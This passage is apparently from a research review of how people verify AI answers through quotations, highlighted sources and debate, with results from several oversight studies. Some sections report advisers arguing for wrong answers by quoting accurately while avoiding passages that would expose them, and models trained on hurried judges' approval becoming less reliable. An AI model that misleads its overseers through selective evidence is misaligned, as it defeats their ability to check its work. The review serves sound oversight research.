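Other researchers kept the answers freely worded but shortened the cited text, which is closer to attaching a quotation. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 version of Google's Gemini first picks short extracts from the source documents, then writes each sentence from a few of them, which become that sentence's citations. The comparison method, ALCE, had the same model cite whole documents. Crowd workers then decided whether each text was fully supported, and the time they took was compared between the two methods.

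| Task | Cited text per sentence, whole documents | Cited text per sentence, extracts | Time, whole documents | Time, extracts | Supported, whole documents | Supported, extracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 844 tokens | 75 tokens | 47 s | 22 s | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Answers to questions | 2,153 tokens | 48 tokens | 59 s | 35 s | 87.6% | 94.4% |

Checking time was 53% lower with extracts for summaries and 41% lower for answers. The paper's table gives only average times, without a margin of error. Each method also produced its own texts, so some of the difference may come from the texts themselves.

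Extracts reduced the amount of text much more than the time needed to check it. For answers to questions, the extracts were 45 times shorter than the documents but took more than half as long to check. Raters can't have read the documents closely, because 2,153 tokens are about 1,600 words (at a typical three-quarters of a word per token), far more than most people read in 59 seconds. They must have searched for the relevant part or given up early, and a rater who gives up early may misjudge the sentence. Extracts may therefore improve accuracy as well as speed, but this comparison had no gold labels to confirm this.

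With shorter citations, support rose for answers to questions but fell by 9.4 percentage points for summaries. Of 109 sentences that raters marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the extract or the one next to it. Slobodkin and colleagues point out that a reader can always open the full document in such cases, but the 22 and 35 seconds don't include the time this takes.

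Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, tested a way around this problem. Their system used GPT-4o to rank all the candidate sentences so that the first few should be enough to settle the claim. Readers saw one sentence and could ask for more, one at a time, until they were ready to decide. In the comparison condition, readers had to decide from a fixed set of sentences chosen by an AI model.

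Five computer-science students judged 100 claims, mostly about facts in Wikipedia. Each student made 20 judgments per condition, for a total of 100 per condition. They gave the correct verdict 94% of the time with ranked sentences and 74% of the time with the fixed set. The margin of error on this 20-point difference would be about 10 points either way if the judgments were independent, but judgments by the same person aren't, and with only five people the real uncertainty is larger. The paper reports no significance test for the user study.

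Nearly all of the gain came from readers being undecided less often. They chose "can't decide" 5% of the time with ranked sentences and 23% with the fixed set. Wrong verdicts were rare in both conditions (1% and 3%). The fixed set often left out something readers needed, and they had no way to get it. Raters given a quotation without a link to its source would have the same problem.

Alt and colleagues measured effort by counting sentences rather than timing readers. Readers used an average of 2.48 ranked sentences, compared with 3.85 in the fixed sets, when 1.88 would have been enough. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, since readers of ranked sentences chose when to stop, while the others saw the whole set at once, whether or not they read it all. The experiment also included only claims that the available sentences could prove or disprove. Ranking should save the least reading on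 claims with no support, because the reader can't stop early and may have to go through the entire list, which contained about 42 sentences per claim in one of the three datasets.

### Checking what a web agent did

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a browser, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. To check its answer, a person may need to know which filters it applied as well as what the pages said. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built an interface that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to pick out the pages the agent relied on, restores them to the state the agent saw, and highlights the relevant parts.

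Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with a standard interface that listed links to the pages visited. Both interfaces included a log of the agent's steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to submit the correct answer, so when the agent was wrong, they had to notice the error and find the right answer.

| | Links | HANSEL |
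|---|---|---|
| Average time when the participant was correct | 167.7 s | 130.4 s |
| Correct overall | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The estimated time saving is fairly reliable for such a small study. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the researchers estimated a saving of 43 seconds, with a standard error of 10 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 63 seconds. Including the trials that participants got wrong barely changed the estimate. However, a researcher watched every session and had asked for correct answers, so participants may have checked more carefully than they would at home.

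The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). With HANSEL, there were two more correct submissions when the agent's answer was right and two more when it was wrong. The published estimate and its standard error are compatible with HANSEL reducing the odds of a correct submission by almost half or multiplying them by more than seven. The results show no sign that HANSEL made people worse at catching errors, but 28 trials per condition is too few to rule that out.

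Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy (p < 0.001). Some participants used the selected pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps, then accepted its answer without checking whether those steps were correct. With HANSEL, participants still submitted a wrong answer in nine of the 28 cases where the agent was wrong, so the added confidence wasn't always justified.

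HANSEL also combines several kinds of help. Participants saw fewer pages, with the agent's filters already applied and the important parts highlighted, and they could correct a mistaken search on the spot. The experiment didn't measure the effect of the highlights separately, but other researchers have tested how highlighting affects speed in ordinary documents.

### Comparing a quotation with its source by eye

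The time saved by quoting depends on the quotation being accurate. If no software has checked it, a careful rater has to compare it with the source, and people make surprisingly many mistakes when they do this. *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation* (Blanchard, Selker and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 178 volunteers decided whether two pieces of text were identical. The texts were random strings of 5, 10 or 15 characters, or paragraphs of one to five short nonsense sentences. Some pairs matched exactly and others differed by one character, sometimes chosen to be hard to spot, such as the digit 1 in place of a lower-case L. A clock counted down from 30 seconds.

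Average error rates were at least 4% and reached 60%, depending on the kind of comparison. Overlaying the texts, one in red and one in blue, made people two to three times faster in almost all cases than when the texts were shown separately. It also made people more accurate with paragraphs, the closest match to a quotation. When the texts were separate, placing one above the other made people up to 27% faster than placing them side by side, with no significant difference in accuracy.

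These figures probably overstate the difficulty of checking ordinary prose, because readers can't use meaning to spot errors in nonsense. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Dechand and colleagues in which 1,047 people compared codes used in secure messaging. Accuracy was about 97% when the codes were sentences and 90% when they were strings of digits and letters. A misquotation that drops several words should also be easier to notice than a single changed letter. But a one-character change can still make a claim false, as when a dose or date has one wrong digit.

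Software can check whether a quotation matches its source exactly, as it did for GopherCite and for the quoted answers in Worledge and colleagues' experiment. It can't tell whether a quotation is misleading out of context. Among 1,383 citations sampled from the experiment's quoted answers, the researchers found three that actually failed to support the text, all because the quotation was misleading out of context. One answer stated that property in India is a "legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The words were exact, but the source was a multiple-choice exercise that asked students whether the statement was correct.

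## Reading-comprehension answers judged in ninety seconds

Judges had 90 seconds to answer a question about a long story. They were right about 67% of the time with only the story and about 73% of the time when they also had attached quotations, and they answered 15 seconds sooner with the quotations. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) measured both effects on the same questions in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They scored the answers against gold labels, which Worledge and colleagues' timing experiment lacked. The judges saw one set of quotations for the right answer and another for a wrong answer, whereas an AI system normally quotes only in favour of its own answer.

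### Stories that take twenty minutes to read

The questions came from a draft of QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about texts of around 5,000 words. Most of the texts are old science-fiction stories, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. To build QuALITY, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write questions with four possible answers. Writers earned a bonus for questions that careful readers answered correctly and hurried readers did not.

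To find those questions, five crowd workers read the question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Other workers read the whole text without a time limit, and their majority vote, together with the writer's answer, determined the gold label. When three new careful readers answered a sample of the questions, their majority answer matched the gold label 93.5% of the time. On about half of the questions, most of the hurried workers chose a wrong answer, but careful readers still answered 89.1% of those questions correctly.

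A short quotation rarely holds everything a reader needs for such questions. Careful readers estimated that 81% of the harder questions and 74% of the easier ones required at least a long paragraph or two of context, although their estimates agreed poorly. Pang and colleagues also used software to select about 300 words from each text by similarity to the correct answer. The best AI model they tested with these excerpts, a model from 2021, answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. They conclude that excerpts alone are not enough, but the result is weak evidence about people because a model of that period could easily fail to understand an excerpt that contained the answer.

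### Two options, each with its own quotations

For the experiment, Parrish and colleagues reduced each question to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A wrong answer counted as tempting if at least three of the five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the careful readers had named it the best distractor. They left out questions with no tempting wrong answer.

Fourteen freelance writers then read the stories and argued for the answer options they were assigned. For each option, the writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three snippets (the study's name for attached quotations) of up to 250 characters each. Writers received 10 cents for every judge who chose a right answer they had argued for, and 50 cents for every judge who chose a wrong one. No AI system took part, so the snippets for the wrong answers came from skilled people who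 knew the story and had good reason to mislead. That is a harder test than an AI system's unintentional errors would be.

The 194 judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a reading test. They could read the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, when the story appeared. In one condition they saw only the story, in another they also saw the snippets for both options, and in the third they saw the story, the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet scrolled the story to that passage and highlighted it. When the time ran out, the material disappeared and judges had 30 seconds to choose. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

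Three judges answered each question in each condition. Judges rotated through the conditions in random order and never saw the same question in two of them. Only the snippets differed between the story-alone and story-with-snippets conditions, so comparing the two isolates the snippets' effect. About a tenth of the tasks were catch trials, which an attentive judge could answer within the time limit. Some of these paired the wrong option with snippets from an unrelated question. Among judges who did at least five catch trials in a condition, the median accuracy on them was 88.9%.

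### One question and its rival snippets

In "Spaceman on a Spree", a story by Mack Reynolds, the space pilot Si Pond retires and goes out to celebrate. One question asks what clearly showed his humility. The right answer is that he didn't realise he would count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, a famous bar, and the wrong one is his quaint behaviour at the banquet where he received a gold watch.

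| Snippets for the right answer | Snippets for the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| In the bar, Si thinks that this is what he used to dream about, alone in his space craft. | His superiors doubted that he had enough shares to live on, but he "didn't have their standards". |
| A woman notices his space pin, and he is "disconcerted" by her change of tone. | He would sooner retire on a small income than make two or three more trips. |
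| She marvels at meeting Seymour Pond, and he is gratified and dazzled by her looks. | He would have preferred a more tangible reward than a gold watch. |

All six snippets are genuine. Those on the right of the table show a man with modest wants, which is close to humility, but none describes how he behaved at the banquet. The full text of the story is on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site. In it, the quaint thing is the watch, and Si spends the speeches "grinning inwardly" because nobody can stop him from retiring.

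A judge with only the story would have trouble finding the relevant scene. At 240 words a minute, a judge can read 360 words in 90 seconds, so anyone who starts at the top reads little beyond the banquet. The bar scene comes more than 2,000 words later. A judge who thinks of searching for "Kudos" can reach it, and a judge with snippets needs only one click. A few lines below the first snippet for the right answer, Si looks round the bar for celebrities and is disappointed to find none. No snippet includes that line, though it is probably the best evidence in the story that he doesn't think of himself as a celebrity.

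The question is still open to argument, because Si puts on his space pin before going out, thinking a little prestige will do him no harm. A judge who had read that part might reasonably doubt that he was humble in the bar.

### Accuracy and time in the three conditions

The appendix to the paper divides the questions by how the wrong answer had qualified as tempting.

| | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
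|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer tempted both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Tempted hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Tempted careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Median time, all questions | 69 s | 54 s | 57 s |

Snippets raised accuracy by 5.3, 3.8 and 9.8 percentage points in the three groups of questions. About half of the questions are in the first group, so overall accuracy works out to roughly 67% with the story alone, 73% with snippets and 71% with arguments added.

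The paper reports no significance test for this comparison. The published dataset covers 1,472 questions, so each condition had at least 4,400 judgments. The margin of error on a difference between two conditions is therefore about two points, or somewhat more because each judge answered many questions. The gain from snippets still looks real, but the loss of two or three points when judges also saw arguments could be due to chance.

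Because half of all guesses are right when there are two options, the percentages understate the change. Suppose that judges find the answer to a share k of the questions and guess the rest. Their accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/2

In the first group, 68.0% corresponds to a k of 36%, and 73.3% to a k of 47%. On this simple model, snippets let judges find the answer to about another tenth of the questions. Snippets closed less than a quarter of the gap between the judges' 68.0% and the 93.5% of careful readers.

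Judges with snippets were both faster and more accurate. Half of them submitted an answer with at least 36 seconds left, apparently feeling no need to use that time to check more of the story.

In the table, judges with only the story did best on questions where the wrong answer had already fooled hurried readers. This puzzled Parrish and colleagues, who had expected them to do worst there. Chance may be part of the reason, since some wrong answers will have collected three votes out of five by luck, which wouldn't carry over to new judges. But chance wouldn't explain why the questions that had tempted only careful readers were the hardest.

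### Right and wrong answers in a two-way choice

Judges must pick one of two answers, so accepting the right one also means rejecting the wrong one. The experiment therefore has one accuracy figure, where a test of single answers would have two, and it can't measure over-reliance. Raters who trusted any answer with a quotation would be no more accurate, because both answers have quotations.

The votes show some sign of that habit. Relative to the story-only condition, judges with snippets chose an option 2.8 percentage points more often for each additional snippet it had, and judges who also had arguments chose it 4.2 points more often. Both effects were statistically significant. Part of this may be sensible, since a writer can probably find more passages to support a true answer than a false one. But the analysis includes votes for both right and wrong options, and writers could add a second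 or third snippet to a wrong answer.

Every option had at least one snippet, so the experiment didn't test what happens when only one side has any. If every snippet, including the first, added 2.8 points, the average of 2.4 snippets would raise an option's share of the votes by nearly seven points, about as much as the rival snippets added to accuracy. That is an extrapolation, and the first snippet's effect could be much larger or smaller than the third's.

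### Why snippets helped

The most likely explanation is that snippets helped judges search. Judges with only the story had to guess which words to search for, and many questions concern motives or feelings that are never named in the story. A snippet showed judges where someone who had read the whole text thought the evidence was, and clicking it took them to that passage and its surrounding lines. This explanation fits both the drop in median time and the accuracy figures, which varied by almost eight points between groups of questions when judges had to search for themselves and by less than two when they had snippets.

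The choice of snippets can inform even a judge who never clicks. Each writer was trying to win, so if the three passages chosen for an option barely touch on it, the story probably contains nothing better. This is true of the wrong answer about the banquet. Rival snippets also let a judge compare the best case for each side, which isn't possible when an AI system quotes only for its own answer.

Parrish and colleagues didn't test snippets without the clickable link, or links without the text, so their results can't separate these explanations. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, those who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate in both conditions that included them. This supports the idea that the content mattered but doesn't prove it, because judges chose whether to read the snippets.

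### Why arguments added nothing

A judge who couldn't check the story properly had no good way to tell the honest argument from the misleading one, which limited how much the arguments could help by explaining how the snippets bore on the question. Judges were more likely to choose an option with a longer argument, by 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although length was not a useful clue because arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

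At an ordinary reading speed, the arguments and snippets alone could also fill the 90 seconds, leaving no time for the story. Two full-length arguments come to about 170 words, and an average set of snippets for both options adds about 200 if each snippet is as long as the rules allowed.

In the survey, 51 of the 91 judges said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that fitted neither description. Judges who read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments also failed to help because they were independent of each other, so neither writer could point out what was wrong with the other's case.

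### Time limits, practice and differences between judges

Small changes to the time limit did little to improve the low accuracy. In a pilot with 55 other judges, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Accuracy was only slightly higher at 90 seconds than at 60, and it tended to be slightly lower at 120 than at 90. The small benefit of longer limits appeared mostly when judges had only the story. The researchers acknowledge that 120 seconds may still have been too short, so that people rushed as much as they did with 60.

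A later experiment suggests that even five minutes is too short. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer QuALITY questions with all four options and no help. Four of their five participants averaged 48.6%, nearly the same as Pang and colleagues' crowd workers had scored in 45 seconds. The two groups answered different questions for different pay, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, extra minutes seem to help most people only a little until they have enough time to read the story.

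Practice mattered about as much as snippets did. In each of the three conditions, judges who completed at least 50 tasks improved by about four percentage points between their first ten and their last ten. Pang and colleagues saw a larger change, from 39.5% in the first round of timed checking to 58.4% in the last, and suspect that workers had learned better ways to search. Parrish and colleagues' judges rotated through the conditions, so practice can't explain the gain from snippets.

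Individual judges also varied a great deal. Judges who did well with only the story were more likely to do well with snippets (a correlation of 0.30) and with arguments (0.43). The correlation between the two conditions with snippets was only 0.15, perhaps because some judges had done as few as ten tasks in each, too few to measure skill accurately. Judges who spent longer per question were no more accurate on average.

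The widest gap between people appeared in Bowman and colleagues' study. Their fifth participant scored 89% without help, 40 points above the others. This person seemed to be an unusually good speed-reader, although the researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating. They excluded the participant because the experiment was meant to test whether help improves judgments that people can't make well alone. Including them would have raised the unassisted average to about 57%.

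### Five minutes, rebuttals and the choice to abstain

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), let each side reply. New writers attacked the existing arguments and could add their own snippets. Judges decided once after the original arguments and again after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each decision and could consult the story throughout.

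The researchers hired 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, so they were stronger readers than the crowd workers in the first experiment. All of them had snippets, because the first experiment had already shown that snippets help. One condition added arguments and the other did not. The follow-up therefore measures only the effect of arguments, and it can't show whether snippets still help when judges have five minutes.

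Judges answered on a seven-point slider, from complete confidence in one option to complete confidence in the other, with abstaining in the middle. Under the weaker incentive, abstaining paid 15 cents, while a slightly confident answer paid 30 cents if it was right and cost 5 cents if it was wrong. A judge whose chance of being right is p earns more by answering than by abstaining when

0.30p − 0.05(1 − p) > 0.15

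which is true once p exceeds about 57%. After finding judges more confident than expected, the researchers changed the payments to 20, 35 and minus 17 cents, which raises the threshold to about 71%. They described the two schemes as rewarding an answer from about 60% and 75% certainty. They also told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task, since several had said they disliked seeming indecisive.

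The table shows the first decision, before any counter-arguments. The last column leaves out abstentions.

| Incentive to abstain | Help | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Weaker | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Stronger | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Stronger | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |

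Arguments again did not help. Under the weaker incentive, judges who read them were confidently wrong more often and confidently right less often than judges who had only snippets. Under the stronger incentive, that difference nearly disappeared. No difference between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant, but the study had at most 16 judges and could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Counter-arguments also made little difference. Under the weaker incentive, judges who read them were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who had only snippets.

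Judges with only snippets were hardly better than chance at spotting their doubtful answers. Under the stronger incentive, their abstentions rose by about 15 percentage points, while right answers fell by 11.5 points and wrong ones by 3.4. Roughly three-quarters of the answers they gave up would therefore have been right, which is barely below their usual accuracy. Judges with arguments did somewhat better, giving up 12.2 points of right answers and 7.1 of wrong ones. The researchers changed the incentive partway through, so different questions and more practice may account for some of these shifts.

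One question from this experiment shows how an accurate quotation can fail to help a judge. The question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same lines, in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters will be displeased. The writer for the wrong answer then argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. To reject that argument, a judge has to know that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no snippet can show.

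Other questions ask about matters such as a story's mood, where both answers are partly defensible. Parrish and colleagues suspect that these questions make reading comprehension an especially poor subject for debate. Debate has since done better on different material. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates between AI systems raised human judges' accuracy on little-known science and technology topics from 41.3% to 57.6%.

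### Asking an AI assistant for the quotation

In both of Parrish and colleagues' experiments, someone else chose the quotations, but Bowman and colleagues' participants could ask for quotations themselves. In the assisted condition, they had the same five minutes and could chat with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant from 2022 that had the story in its context. They scored 76.8% with the assistant and 48.6% without it. The assistant alone scored 59.2%, or 66.9% when it reasoned before answering.

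Participants discovered on their own that quotations were useful for checking answers. One said the most reliable method was to ask a question and then request the passage that contained the answer. When the assistant paraphrased instead, they searched the story for a distinctive term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun". The clickable snippets served the same purposes. However, the 28-point improvement can't be attributed to quotations, because participants also had the assistant's answers and could keep questioning it. Each condition also used a different sample of 100 questions.

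Average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, along with accuracy. People were underconfident without help, and with the assistant their confidence was about right overall. However, the four participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 89 of the 100 questions, and about one in eight of those answers was wrong.

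## Answers judged from selected quotations alone

A judge who never sees the full text depends on what someone else chooses to quote. People still answer most questions correctly when the quotations cover every possible answer, but they do worse when one adviser picks all the quotations. The highest scores come from debates, where judges read arguments as well as quotations. No debate experiment with human judges removed the quotations, so the best evidence on quotations alone is an older study of short exam passages.

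### Sentences chosen to support each answer

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues wrote programs that pick sentences from a passage to support a given answer. The questions came from RACE and DREAM, two sets of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has written passages with four options per question, and DREAM has dialogues with three. Teachers wrote the wrong options to be plausible.

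The researchers first trained models to answer the questions, including versions of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. A search program then took one option, showed a model each sentence of the passage in turn, and kept

the sentence s with the highest p(option | s, question, all options)

where p is the probability that the model gives the option after reading only that sentence. Other programs learned to predict the result of this search. The selection worked the same way for right and wrong options.

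In one DREAM dialogue, two people discuss how life will change in the next 50 years. The question is what they are talking about, and there are three possible answers: possible changes in the future (the right one), computers in the future, and people's imagination. The man predicts that a computer will work like a human brain, and later calls his forecast "only my personal imagination". For each answer, the program found a sentence that made the model over 99% confident in it.

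Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then answered 100 questions from each set after reading one sentence chosen to support one of the options. The table shows how often they picked that option. In each case, the program shown is the one whose sentences persuaded people most often.

| | Option was right | Option was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RACE, no sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| RACE, sentence chosen by a program | 74.6% | 31.1% |
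| RACE, sentence chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| DREAM, no sentence | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| DREAM, sentence chosen by a program | 79.4% | 38.7% |
| DREAM, sentence chosen by a person | 84.9% | 33.5% |

A single genuine sentence made people more likely to pick the answer it was chosen to support. The effect was larger for right answers, but on RACE people picked a given wrong answer about twice as often when they saw a sentence chosen for it. Sentences chosen by people misled readers about as often as those chosen by the program.

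In a second test, people saw the sentences for all the options together, about a fifth of the passage.

| Text shown | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| First few sentences | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences chosen by people | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences chosen for each option, best program | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Whole passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

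The best selections recovered 69% of the gap between no passage and the whole passage on RACE, and 81% on DREAM. Showing the opening sentences instead helped much less.

The advantage of picking evidence for each option over picking it neutrally is less clear. The last selection row shows the best of eight programs, and a different program did best on each exam. The average over all eight was 69.8% on RACE and 77.8% on DREAM, about the same as for sentences chosen because they resembled the question. Better evidence for a wrong answer can also lower accuracy. On DREAM, people scored 75.0% when they read one BERT program's selections and 83.8% when they read another's. The selections that led to the lower score were more persuasive for wrong answers and less persuasive for right ones.

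### Debates with verified quotations

In a debate, two debaters argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) held debates about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the question set that Parrish and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Both studies compared debate with a single adviser (a "consultant") who argued for one of the two answers, which was correct about half the time.

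| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 19 people at New York University, 12 of them student debaters | 21 paid annotators, selected from 30 |
| Debaters and advisers | The same 19 people, or GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Limit per debater per round | 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation | 150 words, including quotations |
| Accuracy with debate | 84% (human debaters) | 88% |
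| Accuracy with a single adviser | 74% (human advisers) | 78% |
| Accuracy without help | Not measured, presumably near 50% | 60% |

A judge with no access to the story can't look up a quotation, so software has to check it. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. Michael and colleagues' interface highlighted text taken word for word from the story in yellow and listed the quotations in story order in a side panel. Khan and colleagues' software removed punctuation and capitalization from each quotation and searched for an exact match in the story. It labelled matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used the same labels with AI judges.

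In both studies, a single adviser could write up to twice as much as each debater, so that judges could receive the same amount of text per round in either condition. Debate still came out ten points ahead in both. The evidence from Michael and colleagues is borderline by itself (p = 0.04), partly because they added the single-adviser condition late and the mix of judges changed over time. Khan and colleagues' result is firmer. They collected 953 judgments on 47 questions, and debate's advantage had a p-value of 0.001 in the version where the human judge asked no questions.

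The gain over no help is harder to measure. Michael and colleagues asked judges before each debate how likely each answer was to be correct, and in 91% of debates the judges' estimates were between 45% and 55%. Khan and colleagues did measure accuracy without help, but on a separate batch of 24 questions, so some of the 28-point difference could come from differences between the questions.

In Michael and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was a much weaker debater than humans. Judges' accuracy was 78% with GPT-4 debates and 80% with a GPT-4 adviser, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 supplied about a third as much new quoted text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted. Khan and colleagues later got better debates from GPT-4-Turbo by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another copy of the model rated most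 persuasive. Both models are much less capable than current systems.

### Reading effort and confidence

Judges needed very little of the story. The human debates lasted an average of 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the text, while sessions with a human adviser lasted 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%. Khan and colleagues capped each transcript at 900 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes just under four minutes to read, while their typical story would take more than twenty. Their judges scored 88%, close to the 89% that careful readers of the full text had scored on hard QuALITY questions. This suggests that good quotations could save a lot of reading, but neither study had its own group read whole stories, and the debaters had to find the passages.

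Confidence was less reliable than accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored judges with the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who is 95% sure scores −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong.

Judges scored an average of −0.89 with human debates and −1.24 with a single human adviser. The penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of the second figure. The judges with a single adviser chose the right answer 74% of the time, but their confident mistakes lowered their scores so much that they would have done better by declaring 50% at the start. Debate judges were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right, but they were still right only 88% of the time when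 at least 95% sure.

Khan and colleagues' judges, by contrast, were underconfident in debates. Excluding judgments made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. An organisation could send the low-confidence cases to someone who reads the full text.

### When a single adviser is wrong

A rater who sees one AI answer and its attached quotations, with no link to the source, is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues' judges chose the right answer 60% of the time when the human adviser argued for the wrong one. Their overall accuracy was 74%, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one. Sixty percent is still above their starting odds, so this isn't over-reliance as defined earlier. But these judges also took turns as advisers and had good reason to be suspicious.

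People with some prior knowledge of the topic have more accuracy to lose. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o argued either one side or both over three rounds, citing reference sources, and judges could ask it questions. A task took about 11 minutes on average. Judges answered before and after the help, so each session has its own unassisted baseline. The figures below for right and wrong advisers are calculated from the study's published breakdown.

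| Help | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser, arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

Accuracy fell by 24 points when the adviser was wrong, about as much as it rose when the adviser was right. This is clear over-reliance, but it barely shows in the average for all single advisers, which fell only from 61.4% to 60.0%. If the adviser were wrong one time in ten and judges behaved the same way, overall accuracy would rise to about 79%, well above their accuracy alone, but they would still accept almost two-thirds of the wrong answers.

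Confidence followed a similar pattern. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. When their confidence ratings were read as probabilities, judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, the latter worse than always answering 50%.

Rahman and colleagues tested arguments, citations and conversation together, so the 24-point loss can't be attributed to the evidence alone. The error analyses of the story experiments suggest how selected evidence contributes. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the single-adviser cases, the judge had failed to get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. These advisers quoted accurately but avoided the passages that would have exposed them. When judges asked for contrary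 evidence, they often got none, as they would have if none existed. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of judges' mistakes with a single adviser.

More generally, Wen and colleagues found that judges can become less accurate when developers train the answering model on the approval of judges who have little time.

### How much of the gain comes from the quotations

Michael et al. and Khan et al. let debaters quote in every condition that offered help, so their human results don't isolate the effect of quotations. Perez et al. varied the quoted text without adding arguments, and a good selection raised accuracy by 21 points on RACE and 41 on DREAM. Those passages averaged only 18 and 12 sentences, so the gains may not carry over to a 5,000-word story.

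Khan and colleagues ran the missing comparison with an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo. It was least accurate when experts could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. The arguments around the quotations mainly helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. Human judges may react differently, especially since AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified.

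Indirect evidence from people supports the same conclusion. In a survey during Khan and colleagues' preliminary rounds, 13 of 16 judges said they relied mostly on quotations. When judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause, present in 67% of cases, was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, though the story often contained better ones.

Michael and colleagues' human advisers revealed more of the story than their debaters did, so the amount of quoted text can't explain why debate beat a single adviser. Judges with a single adviser lacked evidence for the other side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested the possible benefits of debate separately, again with a hidden story and an AI judge.

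| What the AI judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could reply to the other | 77% |

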